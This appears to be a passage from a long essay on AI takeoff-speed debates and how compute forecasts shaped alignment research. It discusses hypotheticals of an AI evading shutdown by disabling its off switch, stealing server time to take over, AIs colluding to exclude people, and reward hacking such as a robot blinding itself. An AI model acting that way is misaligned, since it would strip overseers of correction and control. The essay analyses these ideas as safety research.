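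Yudkowsky also distinguished between engineers whose minds run on faster chips and engineers who merely use them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers worked with computers ten years older or newer, the 18-month doubling time would change by only a month or so. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together. Neither had figures from Intel. Yudkowsky considered the whole model unrealistic, partly because it covers faster minds but not better ones.

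### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power, much larger than advanced AI needs, that is available before the software exists. With an overhang, takeoff can be sudden even if nobody makes a faster chip after AI arrives. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is what holds AI back, then by the time someone writes that software, hardware may be good enough to run it at far more than human speed.

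Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg had developed the argument for a conference the year before, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They began with a forecast they attributed to Moravec and others, that human-level software will probably follow cheap brain-scale hardware within two decades, and so arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if those critics were right.

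Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the brain gives an example. Suppose the best-funded project can just afford that much compute today, and that the amount it can afford doubles every 18 months:

| When the software arrives | Operations per second the project can afford | Copies it can run at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^14 | 1 |
| In 15 years | 10^17 | About 1,000 |
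| In 30 years | 10^20 | About 1 million |

If the software arrives today, the project has one artificial researcher and must wait 18 months to afford a second. If it arrives in 30 years, the project has a million immediately. If the program can use the extra hardware to work faster, the project might instead run a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, each doing a year's work in under nine hours.

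In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that begins at about the pace of Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff both late and smooth. By this reasoning, people who thought the field lacked ideas, as McCarthy did, should expect a sharp takeoff, because hardware would accumulate during a long wait for those ideas. Sandberg feared that a sharp takeoff would leave little time to make AIs docile and would tempt the leading project to neglect safety. He considered slowing Moore's law as a precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to.

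Yudkowsky thought the overhang might already be enormous. In 2008 he debated takeoff with Robin Hanson in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one comment he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, would be enough for a roughly human-level mind, but added that there were "no real numbers behind it". On Moravec's estimate, the overhang would have begun with Blue Gene/L in about 2005.

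The overhang argument assumes that people can discover the software without using most of the available compute. Sandberg offered some evidence for this. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence, so he suspected that progress depended on rare insights that come one after another, and that extra researchers can do little to speed up. But he also listed ways faster hardware had helped, such as by letting researchers use larger datasets. If researchers need their largest computers to find or train the first human-level program, as Moravec's 1976 essay would suggest, they will have little compute to spare when they succeed.

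### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's own main argument did not depend on hardware growth or on an overhang, although he thought an overhang would add to the effect. He asked how much further improvement an AI would gain by reinvesting each improvement in itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size, the total is:

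1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total is 2, and if k is 0.9, it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. If k is below 1, an AI needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in ability, so its self-improvement soon dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. If k is far above 1, the first AI to cross the threshold rewrites its software, buys or steals time on other people's servers, and becomes vastly more capable before anyone builds a new chip factory.

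He thought human evolution was evidence for the last of these. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence had apparently not become exponentially harder to improve. An AI could also redesign its own brain, which people could not do when they built science and industry. In the 2008 debate he argued that a process feeding back on itself should either stall or explode, since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He gave two examples of stalling. A compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, can optimise itself once but gains nothing by doing so again. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving.

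The value of k determines whether growth continues, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky's own example is the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. It had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged promptly, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Similarly, if each AI takes months to train its successor, k could be well above 1 and people could still have time to react.

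### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubted both the mathematics of a sudden takeoff and the idea that one project would get far ahead of the others. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is nearly always ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. In his view, anyone can derive explosive growth by picking two of those factors and leaving out diminishing returns.

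Hanson offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could ever gain a commanding lead by improving itself, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not sped up the team's invention of further tools enough. That is a fair answer, but it means we can learn little from Engelbart's case about an AI whose tools do speed up its work enough.

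Hanson argued against a single winner by distinguishing an AI's architecture, the few design choices that affect everything, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill that developers can accumulate and share. If content matters most, developers trade it, copy it and leak it, and the whole industry advances together. One project could pull far ahead only by finding many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson still thought was "nowhere near enough", and he saw no sign in AI research that such insights were common.

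Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy might grow a hundred or a thousand times as fast. But he disputed Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one AI went from being weak and unnoticed to dominating the world within weeks. Yudkowsky answered that even if no AI outpaced the others, AIs as a group could still outpace humanity, and might agree among themselves to do without people. Hanson thought they would hesitate, because they would rely on the same property rights and other institutions to keep the peace with one another.

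### One project or many

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave the single-project scenario its best-known form. He described the rate of an AI's improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort, but after a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it. If the AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is even faster. A hardware overhang was one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low at the critical stage.

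Bostrom then compared the length of takeoff with the typical gap between competitors. He judged from earlier technology races that the leader might be a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before its nearest rival began, and might then gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. If takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would go through it at the same time. For takeoffs lasting months or years, he thought the outcome could go either way. The scenario of a single dominant project therefore depends on one of the arguments for a sudden takeoff being right, and it fails if rivals can quickly copy the leader's methods.

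Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued against a sudden takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards, since world output has usually taken well over a decade to double.

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff mainly because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful technology before the powerful one. Many people are trying to make AI useful, so an AI that can transform the economy within a year should follow one that can transform it in four. In response to the argument from evolution, he said that human ancestors may have gained the capacity for science abruptly because natural selection had never been selecting for it. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities,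 so they should find the intermediate stages and sell them. On this view, AI has large effects earlier than in a sudden takeoff, because weaker systems change the world first. The main disagreement is over whether the abilities that matter improve gradually or whether most of them depend on some last missing piece, as Yudkowsky thought possible.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned these disagreements into a quantitative model in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less compute for the same ability. If a developer doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

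Davidson assumed that the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of the economy's cognitive tasks AI can perform. Effective compute rises with more spending on chips, more computing power per dollar, and better algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it also does more of the research on chips and algorithms, and its growing usefulness attracts more investment. Both effects raise effective compute further, so AI can take over still more tasks. Tasks that only people can do slow this process, because they become the bottleneck as other tasks speed up.

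Davidson defined takeoff as the period from when AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could perform all of them, so it starts before human-level AI. Its length depends mostly on how much more effective compute the last tasks require than the first 20%. His central guess was about 10,000 times as much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years even with no help from AI.

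Davidson's central estimate for takeoff was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one. He expected superintelligence to follow, probably within a year. The model combines Christiano's gradual start with a finish closer to Yudkowsky's, without relying on a stock of idle hardware. Its weakest input is the size of the gap, which nobody had measured directly. A gap of 100 times would cut the four years in the rough calculation to two, and a gap of a million times would raise them to six.

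### The missing stockpile

Developers' spending on compute is evidence against a large stock of idle chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company had also committed to $895.4 billion of compute. A developer with many unused chips would have little reason to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice.

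Training a model does produce a different kind of hardware surplus. Suppose a developer spends 100 days and 10^26 FLOP on training, which is about 10^19 operations per second. If the finished model needed Moravec's 10^14 operations per second to work at human speed, the same chips could run more than 100,000 copies on the day training ended. Shulman and Sandberg's argument about copying therefore still applies, even though the software did not come late. But to use these chips for a sudden burst of research, the developer would have to take them away from paying customers or the next training run.

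### Can software improve itself on fixed hardware?

The debate has therefore moved towards Yudkowsky's argument about reinvestment, now applied to AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems might improve architectures, training methods and data on existing chips, without waiting for factories to make more. A developer could soon run far more AI researchers than there are human ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses one of the strongest objections, that researchers must test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of compute. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips could spend most of their time waiting for results.

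In many models of such an explosion, the outcome depends on a number called r, which plays a role similar to Yudkowsky's k. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. To see what it does, suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far yields r doublings of efficiency, and that twice the efficiency allows twice as much AI research on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

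- With r at 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress runs away.
- With r at 1, every doubling takes equally long.
- With r at 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades.

The old sequence of two years, one year and six months works only if improvements never get harder to find, which means r would have to be infinite.

Researchers estimate r from past progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one reason these estimates may be too high, which is that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. His example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. In his invented numbers, it makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If developers discover it when their runs are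 small and measure its benefit after the runs have grown, they credit the algorithm with a gain that came partly from more compute. In an explosion on fixed hardware, runs would hardly grow, so that part of the gain would be missing.

Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies are likely to compare algorithms every few months or every year, and compute does not grow much in that time. In another of his examples, with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, which suggests that the new ones are about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the bias, the company should train a model with the new algorithms using only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at constant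 compute. On these numbers, an estimate of r would fall by about a quarter, which could matter a lot if r is close to 1. Davidson's conclusion also relies on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle it.

### Anthropic's threshold

There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research in practice. Between August and October 2026, the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending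 on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who built a well-known compute-based timeline model in 2020, did not work on the assessment but calculated what it would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Algorithmic progress supplies only part of the growth in effective compute, so to double the overall pace without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

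If Cotra is right, people who work ten times as fast make only twice as much progress, whereas in the 1996 argument, researchers who thought ten times as fast would have made progress ten times as fast. The difference comes from limited compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the kind of "muting effects" that Hanson accused Yudkowsky of leaving out. But the tenfold figure comes from Cotra's assumptions. The more direct evidence is an informal report by Anthropic's staff that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. Cotra still considers the finding alarming because repeated acceleration could lead to superintelligence within a year.

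Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in a single year, if AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

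In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for its stock market flotation, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In a version from eight days earlier, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new passage, in which Anthropic attributes the decision to its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not to the observed effects of its current ones. A day before the filing, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

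Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster.

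## Did this view decide what alignment researchers worked on?

Forecasts based on computing power could have influenced alignment research in three ways. A forecast that human-level AI was near would have given researchers a reason to start at once. A forecast of a sudden takeoff would have given them a reason to finish their theory in advance, because they would have no time for trial and error. And if they treated computing power as unlimited, they might have studied idealised agents and neglected the machines engineers could build.

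The Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, is the best place to look for these influences because its research was unusually abstract. The field was also so small that a few people could set its direction. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, at about $1 million each. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company later published, one founder remembered asking in 2016 how to help with AI safety. Some people answered that "you need to be super good at decision theory".

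### MIRI's agenda

MIRI published a technical research agenda in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) lists six supporting papers. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that they wanted an AI that reliably pursues the goals it has, lets its programmers correct their mistakes, and has good goals to begin with.

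Decision theory studies what makes a choice the best one available. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's choice fixed, so defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. But if the opponent is an exact copy of the player, it will make the same choice, so defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal theory that gets such cases right, even if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or makes the same choice as the player only 98% of the time.

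Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Someone with the complete plans of a complicated machine may still not know which of two chutes it will drop a ball into, because working that out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it assumes a reasoner who immediately knows everything that follows from the facts. The problem exists only because computing power is limited, so at least part of MIRI's agenda assumed limited compute.

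An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its off switch. It gains by disabling the switch. If its designers instead offer 12 points for being off, it gains by switching itself off. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent, which removes both incentives. But an agent that values both outcomes equally also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and Fallenstein regarded the method as only a partial solution.

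Value specification is the problem of giving an AI the right goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could write out human intentions as code, so an AI would have to learn them from training data, much as a program learns to recognise cats. They warned that if the data labelled happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the AI might learn to value human-shaped machines that act happy. They wanted the AI to notice such ambiguities and ask its operators about them. MIRI had therefore considered learning from people, although it expected to need a lot of theory first.

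### A computer the size of Jupiter

MIRI chose many of its problems by imagining that computing power was no obstacle. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) explained that the institute looked for problems that researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, he asked how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories and laboratories, to make as much diamond as possible.

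The nearest thing to an answer was AIXI, an ideal agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its environment works. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. If the shorter program predicts that the left button brings a reward and the longer one predicts the right button, AIXI assigns a probability of 8/9 to the reward being on the left and presses that button.

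No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to test infinitely many programs. Even a version limited to programs of up to 100 bits, the length of about 12 typed characters, would have to test about 2.5 × 10^30 of them. A machine running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, and testing one program per operation would need about 800 million years.

With the Jupiter-sized computer, this kind of search could learn to answer questions about pictures or conversations if an indestructible box scored its answers. If the computer could break the box, its best plan might be to set the score permanently to the maximum. The diamond goal comes with no such box or score, so the AI has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. But AIXI's hypotheses only predict what it will observe, and it never examines what they contain. Even if a programmer labeled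 the atoms in one model, the AI might later discover protons, neutrons and electrons and switch to a model with no atoms in it. More computing power does not give the AI a way to find diamond in its model, so MIRI made that a research problem.

Soares defended this method as ordinary practice in mathematics and computer science. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play. No machine could complete this search, but Deep Blue still depended on the idea of searching a tree of moves. Soares hoped that solving alignment problems in principle would likewise provide concepts for solving them in practice, whatever form AI took. MIRI similarly justified its focus on formal theory by saying that little was known about the design of future systems.

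MIRI's stated reasons for its agenda don't depend on a forecast of computer speed. MIRI assumed unlimited compute to see what would still be missing, and the agenda's reference list includes neither Moravec nor Kurzweil. The approach is closer to McCarthy's view that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the computing power. The people at MIRI knew the hardware forecasts well, so the forecasts may have influenced them indirectly.

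Assuming unlimited computation could still mislead researchers, as some of Soares's readers said at the time. One argued that the puzzle about atoms arises only for an agent like AIXI, which has enough computing power to use a single, fully detailed model of the world. An AI with limited resources would switch between several rough models, and the problem would be to keep its concepts matched across them. The reader thought that machine learning experiments were the best way to solve this problem, and that AI developers would have to solve it anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, complained that people who assume unlimited computation avoid asking what an efficient design looks like. He argued that if the brain is efficient, successful AI will probably resemble it.

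Soares replied that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because one can always leave it unused. That is true, but both critics worried about where the assumption directs researchers' attention. Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world, and he strongly expected a clear explanation of the algorithm. He was not sure what Cannell expected, but one possibility he raised was that the programmer would not know either and would say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which is much closer to how developers now build AI.

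MIRI knew about deep learning and deliberately set it aside. In a footnote, Soares called it a powerful tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force. He considered those problems important for making AI more capable but a lower priority for making it safe. If this was a mistake, it lay in expecting that theory would be needed before anyone could make progress on aligning deep learning systems.

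### Near dates and sudden takeoff

MIRI did not justify its agenda by predicting that AI would arrive soon. Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to be useful whether smarter-than-human AI arrived "in ten years or in one hundred", and Soares wrote that the institute made no strong claims about timing. They wanted to start early because they thought safe design required some theory first, and that making no preparations was riskier than doing work that might turn out to be irrelevant. If they had believed AI would arrive within a few years, they would have had a reason to choose work that took less time than studying the foundations of probability and logic.

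There is better evidence that expectations about takeoff mattered. One of the agenda's topics, Vingean reflection (named after Vernor Vinge), is how an AI can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The AI cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because that would require being as intelligent as the successor. It might try to prove that the successor reasons soundly. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on formal proof has trouble trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. People would be unlikely to make this problem an early priority unless they expected AI to redesign itself. Soares and Fallenstein did expect this, and thought people would probably build a system that then created or became a superintelligence.

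This expectation comes mainly from Good's and Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement, which does not depend on a hardware forecast. Hardware had a small influence. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein cite Bostrom's view that an intelligence explosion is especially likely if an AI can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware.

Soares and Fallenstein's main argument against relying on trial and error was that tests never cover everything in the real world. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that people should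 trust a superintelligent system only if they also understand why it should work.

That argument applies at any speed of takeoff, but it is less worrying if takeoff is slow, because people can find many of the surprises in weaker systems. Yudkowsky later made the point in terms of retries. In *AGI Ruin*, he said alignment was possible given a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he feared that people would not solve it in time "on the first critical try".

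Others thought early experiments would be more useful. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and said that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about it. Cannell suggested testing a population of 100 childlike AIs and carrying the safest designs forward. This works only if researchers can use the behaviour of childlike AIs to predict well enough how superintelligent ones will behave, which MIRI doubted.

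MIRI itself soon shifted some of its work towards machine learning. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced learning systems, which would take about half of the researchers' time. MIRI named the 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" to tell the two apart.

### Working with existing methods

A month earlier, a group mostly from Google and OpenAI had published a very different programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

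- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- If it gets a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted.
- Its owners cannot check every decision, such as whether a stray object is rubbish or someone's phone.
- While experimenting, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
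- Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

For each problem, Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that people could run with existing systems. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation, and they contrasted their work with MIRI's, which they described as being at "a more philosophical level".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave three reasons why these problems were becoming more important: the promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. It did not give a date for human-level AI or estimate the brain's computing power. Like MIRI, it presented its research as useful whether the risks were near or distant. Both groups claimed that their work did not depend on a timeline, yet they chose almost opposite programmes, so timelines are unlikely to explain the difference.

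The choice of problems was also partly tactical. In the founders' conversation, one co-author called the paper "almost a kind of political project" and remembered talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support. He now thinks the problems were not quite the right ones, but that the paper helped persuade researchers to take safety seriously.

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, another coauthor, made the fuller case for studying existing methods. He called AI "prosaic" if it matched human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it by running existing techniques, such as reinforcement learning, with enough computing power. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. His evidence was that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods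 that require people to understand thinking.

Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, but it led Christiano directly to questions about how people would train AI. Reinforcement learning could maximise a number that a computer can easily calculate, such as a company's profit, but nobody knew how to make it do what the shareholders wanted. A very capable system that ran a company for profit might make cheaper products, but it might also manipulate officials or extort money from competitors.

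Christiano also answered the objection that researchers should wait until they know what advanced AI will look like. Suppose each design needs a completely different solution, and researchers work now on the most likely design, which has a 25% chance of being the right one. Knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient, which he did not consider enough to justify waiting.

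Dates did affect Christiano's priorities. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, because of diminishing returns. If AI comes late, many other people will have worked on the problem by then. To see the effect, suppose the chance of AI within 15 years is 20%:

- AI within 15 years: 0.2 × 10 = 2
- AI later: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

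The early case then deserves about 71% of the attention, even though it is much less likely. AI that arrives early is also more likely to use existing methods, since people will have had less time to find new ones. This is the clearest link between timelines and the choice of research topic, and it favours work on machine learning over MIRI's theoretical work.

Researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to know that no solution exists. If they were right, it would be important to show this early, because people would then have to coordinate to avoid disaster. He thought the danger would be greater if progress was surprisingly fast or there was a large hardware overhang. He therefore took the arguments for a sudden takeoff seriously, but he did not treat them as a reason to put theory first.

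The two programmes did not remain separate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed that AI should learn from its users what they intend, drew on earlier work that included MIRI's agenda and *Concrete Problems*.

### The scaling turn

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. That is about 18 doublings, or a little over five years of growth at that rate. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only sixfold in that time.

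Moravec and Kurzweil had plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy. OpenAI counted the calculations used to train a single model, which also depend on how much a developer will spend. It attributed most of the growth in that count to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It named data and algorithms as the other causes of progress, but concentrated on compute because compute is much easier to measure.

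OpenAI explicitly used the trend in compute to argue for urgency, concluding that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". But the trend did not create the interest in safety. Dario Amodei, who wrote the analysis, already led OpenAI's safety team, according to Software Engineering Daily's *OpenAI*.

People interpreted the trend in different ways. One post in the forum discussion *On AI and Compute* describes an optimistic first reaction, because so much more compute suggested that AI must be more capable than people had thought. The researcher Ben Garfinkel apparently drew the opposite lesson, that if developers had needed that much compute to reach the performance already visible, their algorithms must have been worse than people had assumed, and that the growth in compute could not last.

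In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the general argument for relying on compute. He described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. He identified search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computation, and advised researchers to stop building in their own ideas about objects, space or other agents and let an AI discover these for itself.

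Sutton's essay does not discuss safety, and it came too late to have started the work on learning from people. OpenAI researchers began that work in 2017, when they used human preferences to train a simulated figure to do backflips. According to a journalist's account quoted in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, Amodei then wanted to go beyond such toy problems, but GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, was too limited. In 2019 he told the journalist, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He hoped for a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

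In the founders' conversation, Amodei said that feedback training was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah added that Amodei's safety team did the scaling work partly because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Amodei said that much the same group had worked on *Concrete Problems* and on learning from human preferences.

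The founders have an interest in presenting commercially valuable research as safety work, and "the whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. But the 2019 remark shows that Amodei had this motive at the time. It also shows that alignment work and the building of larger models influenced each other. Wanting to train models with human feedback was a reason to build larger ones, and the success of larger models then made feedback training more useful.

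Taking compute seriously did not lead some of Anthropic's founders to overlook learned systems or human feedback. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they came to suspect in the mid-2010s that total training compute was the most important ingredient in AI performance. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data, and the team then led the training of GPT-3. The company concluded that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some problems and some safety methods appear only at large scale. It admitted that such research might also speed up the dangerous technology it was meant to make safe.

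One founder remembered visiting Amodei's office and leaving with the feeling that AI was much more serious than expected. Amodei had probably been explaining the "big blob of compute", counting a network's parameters and discussing how many neurons the brain has. The founder recalled this years later, but it is the most direct evidence that comparing computers with brains, as Moravec did, helped bring someone into the field.

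### Timelines in grantmaking

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research now called Coefficient Giving, used a timeline when it set its priorities. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks from advanced AI would be one of its major priorities that year. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

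A forecast of this kind is easier to defend than a specific date, because someone who expects transformative AI around 2060 can still accept a 10% chance by 2036. If the stakes are very high, that chance may be enough for a funder to act on. In a companion essay, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky acknowledged "much room for debate" about giving the cause such high priority, but thought a philanthropist in his position should be willing to take major risks.

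The evidence that brain-based estimates of compute influenced the decision is much weaker. Cotra's model uses such estimates, but she built it at Open Philanthropy in 2020, four years after the organisation made AI a priority. Simpler arguments of the same kind may have contributed in 2016, but a 10% chance could also reflect recent progress in machine learning or expert opinion. The figure also did not determine which research to fund, since a funder who accepted it could reasonably have paid for MIRI's mathematics, experiments with human feedback, or both.

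## How accurate were the compute-based forecasts?

Moravec's forecasts of computer speed have held up well. In *Mind Children* he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives 2008 as the actual year, but IBM's Blue Gene/L was already more than 25 times that fast in 2005. It also exceeded Moravec's later estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14. By 2020 a Japanese supercomputer could perform 10^17 operations per second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). That matches the higher of Bostrom's two estimates and fits the dates he gave for it.

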